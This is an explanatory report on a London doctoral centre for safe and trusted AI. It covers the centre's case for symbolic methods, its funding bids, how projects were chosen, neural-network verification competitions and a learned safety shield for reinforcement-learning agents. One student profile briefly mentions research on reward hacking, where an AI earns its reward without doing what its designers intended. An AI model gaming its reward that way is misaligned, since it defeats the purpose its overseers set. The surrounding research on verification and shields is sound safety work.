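# Symbolic and hybrid AI at the UKRI Centre for Doctoral Training in Safe and Trusted AI

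## What is the centre, and why did it choose symbolic AI?

The UKRI Centre for Doctoral Training in Safe and Trusted Artificial Intelligence is a four-year PhD programme in London, led by King's College London in partnership with Imperial College London. Each student registers at whichever university employs their main supervisor. Like other British centres for doctoral training, it recruits PhD students in yearly cohorts around a shared theme and trains them together. Its theme is making AI systems safe and trustworthy, and its founders chose to pursue this mainly through symbolic AI, in which people write knowledge down as explicit statements and rules and a program reasons over them. The choice was unfashionable, because by 2019, when the first students arrived, most of the attention in AI had gone to deep learning, in which a program learns its behaviour from data.

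UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national funding body for research, funded the centre as part of a £100 million investment in 2018. The investment supported 16 AI centres at 14 universities, and UKRI expected them to train around 1,000 students over eight years. Many of the centres focused on a field of application, such as healthcare, music or environmental risk. King's and Imperial instead focused theirs on safety and trustworthiness, which are relevant to any AI system, and paired them with symbolic AI methods.

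King's planned for five yearly cohorts and about 65 students in all (King's College London, *King's to share in £100 million investment in AI*, 2019). The number of funded places settled at about 12 a year. The centre took in 11 new students in 2020, 14 in 2022 and 20 in 2023, the year of the fifth and last funded cohort. Meroño Peñuela (2022), a member of staff at King's, had advertised 12 funded studentships for that last intake. The centre also admits "aligned" students (the term is unrelated to AI alignment), who join a cohort and its training but get their funding elsewhere, and they may account for the difference. Michael Luck of King's was the first director, and Alessio Lomuscio led on Imperial's side. Elizabeth Black of King's later took over from Luck.

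### Symbolic, data-driven and hybrid AI

In *Reimagining AI Futures*, Black explains to a general audience that there are two main approaches to AI. Data-driven systems, such as ChatGPT, learn from large sets of data to recognise patterns, make predictions or generate content. Symbolic systems apply explicit reasoning procedures to explicit beliefs about the world. A hybrid, or neuro-symbolic, system combines a learned component with a symbolic one.

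A bank that has to decide on loans could use any of the three. Suppose its staff write a program with two rules. It refuses anyone who has defaulted on a debt in the past six years, and it approves anyone else whose monthly repayment *r* would be at most 35% of monthly income *i*. This is a very simple example of symbolic AI. A refused applicant can learn exactly which rule applied and which figure triggered it.

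Suppose a regulator demands that no approved borrower spend more than 40% of income on repayments. The bank can prove that its program complies without testing it on anybody. Approval requires *r* ≤ 0.35*i*, and 0.35*i* is never more than 0.40*i* when income is zero or above, so *r* ≤ 0.40*i* for every borrower the program could approve, including people unlike any past customer. This is a simple example of formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system, or a model of it, meets a stated property in every case covered. The regulator's 40% ceiling is the specification, a precise statement of what the system must or must not do.

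The data-driven bank instead collects the records of hundreds of thousands of past loans and trains a neural network, a large array of adjustable numbers, until its output predicts well who repaid. The attraction is that the network may find patterns no loan officer would have thought to write down, for instance that a certain kind of irregular income is safer than it looks. But nobody wrote a rule, so the bank has none to point to when an applicant asks for a reason. If the bank runs the network on a million old applications and finds no breach of the 40% ceiling, it has learned only about those million. If past loan officers turned down good applicants from certain neighbourhoods, the network will probably learn to do the same; Black makes the general point that such systems replicate whatever biases their data contain. Researchers can prove some things about trained networks, and students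 at the centre have worked on this, but the proofs take far more effort than a line of algebra.

In a hybrid version, the network estimates each applicant's probability of default, *p*, and written rules make the decision: approve only if *p* is below 10%, the applicant has no recent default, and *r* ≤ 0.35*i*. The proof about the 40% ceiling still holds, because it doesn't use *p*. There is no similar proof that the bank rejects everyone who is likely to default, because that depends on how accurate the network's estimates are. The bank can therefore guarantee only what the rules control by themselves, and has to rely on evidence about the network for the rest.

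### The case for symbolic AI

The centre began with concerns about the AI of its day. In a December 2019 leaflet, King's College London's *UKRI Centre for Doctoral Training in Safe & Trusted AI*, the staff wrote that systems for autonomous vehicles and image recognition might be unsafe because nobody had enough assurance about how they would behave. Even where AI worked well, they added, users often got no explanation of its decisions, some decisions broke social norms, bias in data or algorithms could distort the results, and engineers sometimes could not understand what their own system had done.

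The words "safe" and "trusted" in the centre's name come from these worries. On its website, the centre defines an AI system as safe when "we can provide some assurance about the correctness of its behaviour", and as trustworthy when an ordinary user's confidence in it, and in how it makes decisions, is "well-placed". Neither definition mentions symbolic AI, and any kind of system could meet them, so the centre needed a separate argument that symbolic methods are a good way to make AI safe and trustworthy. Its argument is two sentences long and contains four claims.

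One claim is that people can verify explicit models. "Model" here means a description of a system that someone can read, like the bank's two rules, not a trained network. A person or a program can check such a description against a specification.

Another reason is that people can guarantee the solutions they derive from explicit models. Verification checks a finished design for violations, whereas this approach starts from the model and computes a solution that cannot violate it. At the launch, King's gave the example of automated planning. A planner receives a description of the available actions, including what each one requires and changes, and searches for a sequence that reaches the goal. The search only allows steps whose requirements are met, so King's described the resulting solutions as correct by construction.

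The centre also claims that explicit models can provide explanations people understand and let users collaborate and interact with an AI system. The bank's rules show how both might work. The applicant learns which rule led to the refusal, and can answer that the recorded default was a clerical error or ask what smaller loan would pass. This exchange is possible because the applicant can refer to the same rule the program used.

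The claims about verification and guarantees serve safety, since they concern assurance of correct behaviour. Those about explanation and collaboration serve trust, and the centre says so directly, calling them "key for developing trust in a system". The research fields that King's named in 2019 divide along much the same line:

- Verification and testing, to give guarantees about behaviour, and planning, to produce solutions that are correct by construction, bear mostly on safety.
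- Argumentation and dialogue, which supports explanation and joint decisions between people and machines, and human-oriented AI, which aims at better communication between the two, bear mostly on trust.
- Logic, for representing knowledge and reasoning over it, underlies all of these. Work on norms guides behaviour within organisations, and work on provenance tracks where data came from so that people can find and correct anomalies.

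The claims about verification and guarantees are more secure than those about explanation and collaboration. They follow from what a proof is, wherever someone can write an adequate model and finish the proof. The claims about explanation and collaboration are about people, so only studies with people can settle them. Two rules are easy to follow, but if a program uses four thousand to reach its answer, an ordinary borrower would get very little out of reading the complete record of its reasoning. Black says a trusted system has to be able to explain its decisions to people from all walks of life, and that people also need to know when and how someone is using AI on them.

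The main gap is between the model and the world. The proof about the bank's 40% ceiling used the income on the application form. If the applicant exaggerated it, or loses the job a week later, the theorem is still true but the borrower cannot pay. The specification can also be wrong. A ceiling on repayments does not protect someone whose rent already takes 60% of their income, because the rule leaves out rent. People who work on verification know this well. *Quest for correctness*, the opening lecture of a course on the subject at RWTH Aachen, teaches that any such verification is "only as good as the model of the system". The thesis *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) likewise warns near the start that all its results hold in the ideal model, and that what they imply for reality depends on how well the model describes it. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025)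 states that formal verification can give a 100% guarantee, but only under specified assumptions. It adds that the methods of mid-2025 could not give strong assurance about the behaviour of frontier systems, the most capable AI models. A guarantee about a model therefore holds in the world only if both the model and the specification are right. No proof inside the model can establish that, so it takes measurement, testing and argument with the people affected. Symbolic AI helps here because its assumptions are written down, so a critic can see that the rule omits rent.

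### "Model-based" and "symbolic", "confidence" and "well-placed confidence"

The centre has alternated between two names for its methods, "model-based AI" and "symbolic AI". King's used "model-based AI" at the launch in February 2019 and in the leaflet of December 2019. In October 2020 Francesca Toni, one of the centre's co-directors at Imperial, advertised a programme focused on "symbolic AI" in *At least 12 PhD studentships available* (Toni, 2020). Meroño Peñuela (2021) used "model-based" in an advertisement in November 2021, and Meroño Peñuela (2022) used "symbolic" six months later. The current website uses "symbolic" in its main text, but the training activities listed in *PhD programme* (UKRI CDT in Safe and Trusted AI) still include "model-based techniques".

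"Symbolic" and "model-based" are two labels for the same thing here. An older web page from King's College London and the centre's present site both describe techniques that "provide an explicit language for representing, analysing and reasoning about systems", in sentences that differ only in their first word. A few days after Toni's advertisement for "symbolic AI" went round in October 2020, the centre announced that its new students were starting a five-part course on "Model-based Techniques". The choice of word made no difference to the research programme. "Symbolic" is clearer to readers today, though, because they are likely to take "model" to mean a trained network such as the one behind ChatGPT, which is nearly the opposite of what the centre meant.

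A smaller edit to the definition of trust matters more. At the launch, the centre defined a trusted system as one in which people could have confidence in the system's decisions and its reasons for them. The definitions in the 2019 leaflet and the November 2021 advertisement both require that the average user "can have confidence" in the system. By May 2022, the centre had changed the phrase to "well-placed confidence" and "trusted" to "trustworthy".

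Under the earlier wording, a system could earn the label by being persuasive. A loan program that gave every refused applicant a fluent, friendly and false explanation might inspire enough confidence to qualify. It fails under the later wording, which requires the confidence to be deserved. The change also connects the two halves of the centre's name. An explanation now has to be faithful to what the system did, and the assurance that makes a system safe becomes one of the grounds on which a user may reasonably trust it. Black has since tightened the definition of "safe" as well. Instead of "some assurance", she requires formal, technical guarantees that a system will behave as intended and will not violate its safety constraints.

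### The STaR-AI bid

In 2023 UKRI ran a new competition for AI doctoral centres. Black, with five colleagues from King's and three from Imperial, bid for a successor centre in Safe, Trusted and Responsible Artificial Intelligence (STaR-AI). Panels met that April and invited 32 of the outline proposals to the full proposal stage. The summaries that UKRI (2023) published include the STaR-AI team's, which is the fullest statement of why these researchers think symbolic AI is worth training people in.

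The team divided AI techniques into "data-driven" and "symbolic/model-based", and argued that symbolic AI is particularly well suited to safety and trust. Three of their reasons repeat the 2019 case: symbolic methods make explanation easier, make verification and guarantees easier, and allow more meaningful collaboration with users. The new reason is that symbolic AI gives people a shared vocabulary on which to base their understanding. At the bank, a lawyer, a programmer and a customer can all discuss what "a default in the past six years" should include, but they couldn't discuss an individual number in a neural network in the same way.

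The team conceded that deep learning and other data-driven methods had made significant advances, but said that these "tend to be more difficult to explain and to analyse". They also argued that, because data-driven AI was surging in popularity, the country needed people who knew the complementary symbolic methods. This argument holds even if symbolic AI never outperforms machine learning, provided that some of the work of making AI safe calls for skills that most newly trained researchers will not have.

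"Complementary" marks a change of emphasis. In 2019 King's had presented model-based AI as the core of the programme and listed data science and cybersecurity among the related areas that would supplement it. The STaR-AI team promised that students would gain expertise in both approaches and learn to combine them in hybrid systems that "exploit the advantages and counter the weaknesses of each approach". Black makes the same case in her own article, presenting hybrids as the way to scalable AI that people can verify and trust. She adds that they might reduce the need for energy-intensive training on large datasets. The claims for symbolic AI also became more modest. The launch announcement said that model-based solutions "can be guaranteed as safe and correct", whereas the bid said that symbolic methods support such guarantees "more easily" than the alternative does.

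The bid depends most on its promise about hybrids but argues for it least. The bank's hybrid kept its guarantee because the guaranteed property did not depend on the network, but many important properties do. A rule that a car must stop for pedestrians is simple to write and reason about, but if a network has to recognise the pedestrians and misses one, the rule is never applied. The hybrid then has the weakness of its learned part, and the symbolic part cannot counter it without an independent check on the network's output. Whether a hybrid combines the strengths of its two parts or their weaknesses depends on how its designers join them, which a one-page summary could hardly settle.

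UKRI announced the results at the end of October 2023, on the eve of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. It put £117 million into 12 centres. STaR-AI was not among them, but SAINTS, the University of York's centre for the lifelong safety assurance of autonomous systems, was. The York team, led by Ibrahim Habli, also put safety first, writing that nobody should trust an inherently unsafe system, but focused on how AI systems change after deployment. Further training alters the systems, and the people and organisations around them change too, so assurance from launch day may no longer hold a year later. The team planned to train 60 researchers, in contact with users, industry and regulators, to keep such systems safe for as long as they are in use. Its summary does not commit it to any one family of AI techniques.

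The centre would have no UKRI-funded successor from that round, but the outcome doesn't show what the reviewers thought of symbolic AI or the centre's other methods. UKRI's announcement gave no reasons for the selection, and 20 of the 32 invited bids were not funded, including two others with "responsible" AI in their titles.

The centre carried on without new cohorts of its own. For entry in 2024 it offered at least four studentships at King's, all for aligned students, according to the UKRI CDT in Safe and Trusted AI's *Apply Now* page. In 2026 it held a three-day research workshop on AI safety in the communications sector in April and its annual showcase in June, according to its news page. King's also kept the name of the failed bid, STaR-AI, which is now a King's Prize Doctoral Programme. King's College London runs the programme across its departments of informatics and digital humanities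 and its law school, and describes it as building on the centre's success. The description mentions new verification techniques for certifying that AI systems are safe, the effects of AI on work, and collaboration between people and AI, but not symbolic AI.

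## How did the emphasis shape supervision and the choice of projects?

The emphasis on symbolic AI first affected students through the people available to supervise them. The UKRI CDT in Safe and Trusted AI names six areas in which King's and Imperial are especially strong, which closely match the fields King's listed in 2019: logic and verification, automated planning, computational argumentation, norms, provenance and human-centred AI. In computational argumentation, researchers represent claims and the reasons for and against them, so that a program can work out which claims survive the objections. Norms are rules about what people and programs in an organisation may, must and must not do.

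### The supervisors

The seven people who directed the centre in October 2020, when Toni advertised its places, worked mostly on norms, verification and argumentation. Michael Luck, the director, had studied norms, trust and formal models of agents, which are programs or robots that act on their own, according to King's College London's *Professor Michael Luck*. REPHRAIN, a British research centre on privacy and online harm, describes Natalia Criado as an expert in norms. The verification specialists were both at Imperial. Alessio Lomuscio writes in King's College London's *Professor Alessio Lomuscio* that his group verifies autonomous systems, including swarms of robots and systems built through machine learning. Francesco Belardinelli works on logical languages for AI and on safety in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward, according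 to UKRI CDT in Safe and Trusted AI's *Dr Francesco Belardinelli*.

The other three worked on argumentation. Black models dialogues in which people and machines exchange arguments, so that a person can challenge an AI system's decision (UKRI CDT in Safe and Trusted AI, *Professor Elizabeth Black*). Toni lists a research chair in explainable AI based on argumentation among her posts (*Francesca Toni*). Odinaldo Rodrigues combines argumentation with knowledge representation and neuro-symbolic techniques (King's College London, *Dr Odinaldo Rodrigues*). None of the seven was an obvious planning specialist, but King's had a research group for planning. *Multi-Agent Systems Research at King's College London* (Black, Brandão and colleagues, 2022) places most of the university's work on multi-agent systems in two groups, Distributed Artificial Intelligence and Reasoning & Planning.

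The centre seems not to have published any rule on who could supervise. The closest rule covers where students register, which determines only who awards the degree. A supervisor could stay involved after moving to another university. In March 2022 Ringert, a software engineering researcher, advertised a project with Mohammad Mousavi of King's and explained that, because of changes of university, Mousavi would lead and Ringert would be an external supervisor.

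Without such a rule, the focus may have come from the expertise of existing staff. Academics tend to propose projects in fields they know, and when King's launched the centre it pointed to both universities' reputation in model-based AI. It's hard to tell whether the founders chose symbolic AI because they believed the arguments for it or because their colleagues already worked on it. Both reasons probably applied, since people who have spent their careers on verification are likely to be convinced of its value.

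Of the seven, only Black and Belardinelli remain in the leadership team; the centre's *People* page lists the other five as former members. According to the centre, the current team also includes Alessandra Russo, who works on applied computational logic; Caitlin Bentley, a lecturer in AI education; and Martim Brandão, who leads a laboratory for responsible robotics. Logic and argumentation are still well represented, but the team's interests now extend further into the social side of AI.

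### How applicants and projects were selected

Supervisors advertised projects on the centre's website. Ringert warned readers that projects as well as applicants competed for funding. A supervisor's idea therefore became a PhD only if a strong enough candidate chose it.

In the round that closed in April 2024, applicants to the UKRI CDT in Safe and Trusted AI ranked up to three advertised projects or proposed one of their own. Under the centre's *How to make an application to King's College London*, those with their own idea entered the code OWN-PROJECT on the form and named any supervisors they had in mind. All applicants then wrote a three- to four-page research proposal for their first choice, describing the challenges they wanted to address, existing research and what they might try. Those proposing their own project also had to explain its relevance to safe and trusted AI.

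A selection panel considered the eligible applications, and supervisors who liked a candidate could arrange to talk with them or ask them for a second proposal on the supervisor's own project. The project's supervisors and a panel of other academics interviewed shortlisted candidates for up to an hour. They were likely to ask about the candidate's fit with the centre's research aims and to assess technical ability, for which the candidate might have to read scientific papers and solve problems. The supervisors or the centre's directors could ask for further interviews.

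The emphasis still applied after admission. Students could adjust their projects only if their supervisors agreed and the work would "remain within the focus areas" of the centre. Lomuscio's research group at Imperial, SAIL, gives its direct applicants more freedom. SAIL's *PhD Opportunities* says that a PhD proposal isn't binding and that students often change direction after talking to their adviser. Some of the centre's supervisors were also flexible before admission. Mohammad Abdulaziz of King's, advertising two projects there, wrote that the descriptions were only indicative and students could shape the work to their preferences.

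### The rule on symbolic components

The centre's FAQ for applicants gives the clearest statement of what the emphasis required. One answer, about whether the centre did only symbolic AI or also AI based on learning, said that proposals using machine learning were welcome but had to be "explicit and clear about their symbolic components" and about how these make AI safer and more trustworthy. The rule was on the application page in 2024 but may be older, because another answer in the FAQ is dated July 2021.

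The rule did not exclude any topic. A student could work on language models, medical images or self-driving cars, provided the proposal gave symbolic methods a specific role in making the system safer or more trustworthy.

How strict the rule was depends on what counts as a symbolic component, which the centre didn't define. The component might be part of the finished system, like the written rules in the bank's hybrid loan program, or only part of the method of checking it, as when a researcher writes a specification in logic and proves that a trained network meets it. The centre also said that "some machine learning can also be symbolic". For example, if the bank's program searched its past loans and produced a readable rule, such as refusing anyone who missed two payments in a year, it would have learned from data and still have a rule to show the applicant.

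### Projects with symbolic AI at their core

Some advertised projects, such as Abdulaziz's two, easily met the rule because they were symbolic throughout. One of his concerned formal reasoning about programs in Golog, a language for controlling agents in which the programmer states in logic what each action requires and changes. He placed both in the general area of formalising theoretical computer science in proof assistants, which are programs that check mathematical proofs step by step.

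His other project was to verify matching algorithms, which pair things up so that nothing belongs to two pairs. They can be used in kidney exchange, where patients have relatives who are willing to donate but incompatible. Two such patients can help each other if each one's relative can donate to the other. For example, if the possible exchanges among four patients are A with B, B with C, and C with D, then pairing A with B and C with D gives all four a kidney, but a program that starts by pairing B with C leaves A and D unmatched, so only two patients receive one.

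Nobody could spot the mistake if there were hundreds of patients instead of four. The project description on FindAPhD, a site that lists doctoral projects, says that fewer people might live if such a program had a bug. It suggests that the student use an interactive theorem prover, software that fills in the details of a proof, down to the axioms, once a person has supplied the main steps. The finished proof could show that the program finds the largest possible number of exchanges for any group of patients. The student might also devise new criteria for judging a set of exchanges and prove properties of them. The project concerns the correctness of an ordinary algorithm and doesn't require a neural network.

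Ringert and Mousavi's project, on the "co-evolution of symbolic AI with data and specifications", seems to have been about keeping explicit models up to date as the data and requirements around them change, so learning seems to have been part of it from the start, alongside symbolic methods. The earlier work that Ringert lists as related includes a specification language for reactive systems, which respond continuously to their surroundings, and methods for learning models of how software behaves.

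### The April 2024 list

The 23 projects advertised in April 2024 cover a much wider range. At least three clearly combine symbolic methods with machine learning. One pairs large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, with a program that reasons over a knowledge graph, which stores facts as linked statements. Another uses neurosymbolic methods to learn causes and effects from data.

The third project is *Verification of Autonomous Agents in Uncertain Environments*. Unlike the purely symbolic kidney project, the centre describes it as a study of groups of agents that use neural networks to perceive their surroundings and control their movements. The student would develop algorithms to prove, for instance, that such agents reach their goal while avoiding obstacles, and would test the algorithms on autonomous wheelchairs in crowded places. Researchers can already verify a single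 decision by a network and have begun to verify sequences of decisions by one agent, but they have done little with several agents at once. According to the description, purely symbolic methods will fail in the most complex cases, where the student would combine them with data-driven methods and accept guarantees that hold with a certain probability. The project fits the rule well because the description gives the symbolic part a clear safety purpose and states its limits.

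Other projects on the list start from methods that are not symbolic. Differential privacy adds carefully measured random noise to a computation so the result reveals very little about any one person in the data. Conformal prediction turns a model's single answer into a set of answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate, say 90% of the time, as long as new cases resemble those used to calibrate it. Both give mathematical guarantees, so they fit the centre's definition of a safe system, but neither needs an explicit model of the world. A student could add one, for example by using conformal prediction to estimate how often a robot will break a rule written in logic. Whether a given project satisfied the centre's rule would depend on additions like this.

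A few projects are hard to judge by the rule because their main subject is the effect of AI on society. *Robotics and Social Justice* would combine computer science and social science, and another project would use visualisation to examine the ecological impact of machine learning. The first came from the Responsible Robotics and AI Lab, which Brandão leads, so here too the projects on offer reflected staff interests.

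### A proposal without a symbolic component

*Towards Robust Reasoning in Language Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* looks like the hardest of the 23 to reconcile with the rule. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to reverse-engineer a trained network and find out which internal computations produce its behaviour. One applicant published the proposal he had written for this project, which gives a rare view of how a candidate understood the centre's requirements. Masters (2024), in *Towards Robust Reasoning in Language Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, planned three lines of work:

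- He would train sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break down a model's internal activity into a small number of active features, on models of different sizes and designs, to see whether the same patterns appear in all of them.
- He would look for new interpretability algorithms, because existing autoencoders make systematic errors when they reconstruct that activity.
- He would use what he learned to steer models by intervening on their internal activity.

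None of this is a symbolic component in the centre's sense. The proposal uses formal grammars and graphs of logical steps only to test whether a model can reason. Masters argues that the work would make language models safer, which meets half of the rule, but he gives symbolic methods no part in making them safer. On a strict reading of the rule, the panel should have asked him to revise the proposal. But one application isn't enough to establish how the panel applied the rule or what the project's supervisor had in mind.

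### How far the projects can be compared

These examples can't establish that the centre drifted away from symbolic AI. The Golog, matching and co-evolution projects come from earlier or undated advertisements and aren't a representative sample of what was on offer at the time. The 2024 round was also unusual, because the centre no longer had its own studentships to award and offered only a few aligned places at King's. Imperial, where Lomuscio and Belardinelli work on verification, could not lead any of them.

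With so few places, most of the 23 projects probably found no student in that round. Outside funding also influenced the topics. The telecommunications company BT co-funded one of the 2024 studentships, which was tied to a particular project. In 2025 the centre advertised a single place, for research on how members of the public could help audit AI systems that write articles. The successful candidate would contribute to a larger project on auditing AI for harm.

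### What the students worked on

Student profiles are better evidence than advertisements because they describe projects that students took up. Four of 12 profiles published by the UKRI CDT in Safe and Trusted AI mention logic or explicit knowledge as part of the method. Omar Adalat uses temporal logic, which can express what must always or eventually happen, to keep reinforcement learning safe. Basak Kocaoglu is developing a logical framework for reward hacking, in which an AI system earns its reward without doing what its designers wanted. Ma'ayan Armony applies common-sense knowledge to robot planning, and Katharine Sparks combines knowledge graphs with language models. Sparks's topic is so close to the one on the 2024 list that she may well have taken that project.

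Another 12 profiles from the UKRI CDT in Safe and Trusted AI include four more of this kind, bringing the total to eight out of 24. The four cover neurosymbolic argumentation, the verification of machine learning, model-based AI for financial markets, and teaching neural networks to reason logically. The other 16 cover topics such as predicting crime in London, explaining why a network has labelled an image a deepfake, inclusive robotics, and the fair division of goods.

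The true share is probably higher than a third, because the students' short descriptions of themselves leave a lot out. Israel Shitta's profile is about explainable AI in general, but King's College London's *Israel Shitta* lists argumentation among his interests and Black as his main supervisor. The 24 are only some of the centre's students and were not chosen to be representative. A few students, though, clearly work on machine learning with no obvious symbolic part. Nathalie Kirch studies mechanistic interpretability and the robustness of language models, and considers progress in interpretability crucial to safe AI, according to UKRI CDT in Safe and Trusted AI's *Nathalie Kirch*.

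Black describes the centre's research as a "broad spread of work". Her examples are explanations tailored to different social and cultural groups, AI that encourages positive interactions on social media, and ways to align AI with human values. Each is a problem for which the researcher and the supervisor choose the method. A supervisor's strong commitment to logic shows in the students' topics. In Belardinelli's laboratory at Imperial, doctoral students work on verifiable reinforcement learning for several agents, provable limits to how much a system forgets as it keeps learning, and "shields" that block a learning system's unsafe actions, according to FMAI Lab's *Current members*.

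## How do the students' hybrid methods work, and what do they guarantee?

The hybrid loan program used a network for the estimate and written rules for the decision. Three of the centre's students, all at Imperial, combined symbolic methods with machine learning in other ways. Patrick Henriksen used symbolic reasoning to check networks after training. Alexander Goodall put a logical rule between a learning agent and its environment, and Fabrizio Russo let people edit which inputs a network may use. Each method comes with a mathematical guarantee, but the guarantees cover very different things.

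### Verifying a trained network

Henriksen was the centre's first graduate. In an interview published by STAI CDT (2023), he explained that his thesis, *Robust Neural Networks: Verification, Training, and Repair*, offers ways to prove that a network is robust, train networks to be more robust, and repair unwanted behaviour after training. A robust network still performs well when something disturbs its input, such as noise, a change in lighting or a deteriorating sensor.

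Researchers most often try to prove local robustness. A network is locally robust at a photograph it labels correctly if changing the brightness of any of the pixels, each by at most a small amount ε, never changes the label. This property is narrow, but a broader one, such as recognising pedestrians correctly, can't be checked because nobody knows how to specify, in terms of pixels, what makes an image a picture of a pedestrian. Testing can't prove even local robustness because there are far too many combinations of changes to try, so a verifier calculates with whole ranges of inputs at once.

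A neuron typically computes a weighted sum of its inputs and then applies ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂), where x₁ lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and x₂ between 0.1 and 0.2. The difference is smallest at 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 and largest at 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. Both are positive, so ReLU changes nothing, and the output lies in [0.2, 0.5] for every input in those ranges. The verifier repeats this calculation layer by layer until it has a range for the network's output, which it compares with the specification.

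Plain ranges lose information about where a number came from. x − x is always 0, but if x lies between 0.4 and 0.6, interval arithmetic lets the two copies of x vary separately and gives [−0.2, 0.2]. *Optimized Symbolic Interval Propagation for Neural Network Verification* (2022) describes this as the dependency problem. The problem matters in neural networks because the same input reaches many neurons.

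For example, let a network's output be ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with the same ranges as before. Plain intervals give [0.4, 0.6] − [0.2, 0.5] = [−0.1, 0.4]. A symbolic verifier keeps the expressions instead of replacing them with numbers, so it can simplify x₁ − (x₁ − x₂) to x₂ and conclude that the output lies in [0.1, 0.2]. If the specification requires an output above zero, the symbolic bounds are tight enough to prove it, but the plain intervals are not.

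The expressions are only exact while each ReLU is clearly on or clearly off. If a neuron's weighted sum could be anywhere from −0.1 to 0.3, ReLU bends within that range and no single linear expression describes it. Henriksen and Alessio Lomuscio built a verifier called VeriNet that deals with such neurons, and *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022) includes their outline of it. For a ReLU network it works roughly like this:

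1. VeriNet encloses each bent function between straight lines. This produces a simpler, linear description that covers everything the network can do, and usually some things it can't.
2. A solver looks for an allowed input that breaks the specification in the simpler description. If there is none, the real network must meet the specification too.
3. If the solver does find one, it may exist only in the simpler description, so VeriNet also searches for a violation by the real network.
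4. If the question is still open, VeriNet splits it into cases, such as one where a neuron's sum is negative and one where it is positive. ReLU is exactly linear in each case, which makes the bounds tighter.

With unlimited time, this ends in either a proof or a real counterexample. But *n* undecided neurons can lead to 2ⁿ cases, so 30 can produce more than a billion. Symbolic bounds don't remove the problem because they can still be far too loose when the input ranges are wide, as *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) notes.

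### How large a network can researchers verify?

Teams compare their verifiers at an annual competition, VNN-COMP. In 2021 VeriNet entered nine benchmarks, according to *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (2021). One was ACAS Xu, a set of networks with only 300 neurons each that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. In 2022 it entered every benchmark, including one built on an image classifier with 138 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). VeriNet did not necessarily solve the benchmarks it entered, and some of the problems about that classifier allowed only a single pixel to change.

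The competition had eight teams and 25 benchmarks in 2025, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025). *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) lists 13 tools. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck was close behind with 3,108. Researchers at Stony Brook University produced it in two months by having Anthropic's Claude write the code.

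The people who set the problems often shrink the networks so that verifiers have a chance, so a 94% success rate doesn't mean that verification is nearly solved. The vision transformers in the ViT benchmark share their basic design with today's large models, but they have two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters, and label only about 60% of images correctly. In a benchmark on chatbot safety, a language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, but the proof covers only a tiny classifier that takes those numbers as input. The largest image classifier in the benchmarks still has 138 million parameters, as in 2022, while large language models have billions. Ladner and colleagues call the verification of neural networks "an open problem".

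Even among networks of moderate size, a more accurate network can be harder to prove robust. One 2026 benchmark uses networks trained for robustness with a method that Lomuscio helped to develop. On 10,000 small photographs, with ε set at 2/255 of the brightness scale, one network labelled 83.5% correctly, and the verifier proved robustness for 66.0%. A wider version labelled 85.4% correctly, but the verifier proved robustness for only 60.3%. The verifier reached its 1,000-second limit without an answer on 14.3% of the images for the wider network, compared with 6.6% for the narrower one.

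The verifiers also make mistakes. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and the winner gave one. Rounding is another problem, because many proofs assume exact arithmetic, which computers don't use. The organisers tightened their rules on rounding in 2026, but Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases can still give different results on different software. Henriksen now works on robustness at Safe Intelligence, an Imperial spinout that helped pay for the 2026 competition.

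### Shielding a learning agent

Local robustness concerns a single decision by a trained network, but an agent that learns by trial and error makes millions of decisions and can do damage while it is still learning. A shield checks each action before the agent takes it and replaces it if it looks dangerous. Classical shields need a trustworthy model of the environment in advance, which is often unavailable. Goodall and Belardinelli (2023), in *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, removed this requirement by having the agent learn the model. The centre's grant supported the work.

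People still write the safety rule, as a logical formula. One of the paper's examples is ¬collision ∧ (red-light ⇒ stop), which means "don't have a collision, and if there is a red light, stop". The experiments used Atari games. In Seaquest, where a submarine rescues divers, the formula forbids surfacing without a diver, taking a hit and running out of oxygen. The method then works as follows:

1. As the agent plays, a neural network called DreamerV3 learns to predict what each action leads to and whether the result breaks the formula. This network is the world model.
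2. Two policies, or ways of choosing actions, train inside the world model. The task policy tries to score points, and the backup policy only tries to avoid breaking the formula.
3. Each time the task policy proposes an action, the program simulates 512 possible futures that start with it. The simulations last 15 steps, and a separate learned estimate of later danger extends the check to 30.
4. If at least 99% of the futures obey the formula, the agent takes the action. If six or more of the 512 break it, the backup policy chooses instead.

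Goodall and Belardinelli trained DreamerV3 agents with and without the shield for 10 million steps on each of five games.

| Game | Violations, no shield | Violations, shield | Best score, no shield | Best score, shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | 18,745 | 12,638 | 14,738 | 44,467 |
| Double Dunk | 877,499 | 66,248 | 24 | 24 |
| Enduro | 167,933 | 132,147 | 2,369 | 2,367 |
| Kung-Fu Master | 427,476 | 10,936 | 97,000 | 117,200 |
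| Seaquest | 73,641 | 40,147 | 4,860 | 145,550 |

The shield cut violations by 97% in Kung-Fu Master but by only 21% in Enduro, a racing game. Rainbow, an older algorithm with no safety mechanism, committed fewer violations in Enduro than the shielded agent did. Goodall and Belardinelli ran each agent only once per game, so chance may explain some of the smaller differences. They suggest that scores rose because obeying the rules also helps a player win these games, which won't be true of every task.

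Thousands of violations remained even in the best case. The agent has to learn the world model from scratch, so at first the shield can identify almost no dangers. Learning through violations is acceptable in a video game, but not in a car, where they can include collisions.

The theory shows what else is lost when the world model is learned. The shield needs to estimate the probability that the agent will obey the formula for the next 30 steps. Let ε now stand for the largest acceptable error in that estimate, and δ for the chance that the error is larger. If the simulated futures came from the true environment, the number required would be

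m ≥ (1 / 2ε²) ln(2/δ).

With a learned world model, half of the acceptable error has to cover the model's own mistakes, and the requirement becomes

m ≥ (2 / ε²) ln(2/δ).

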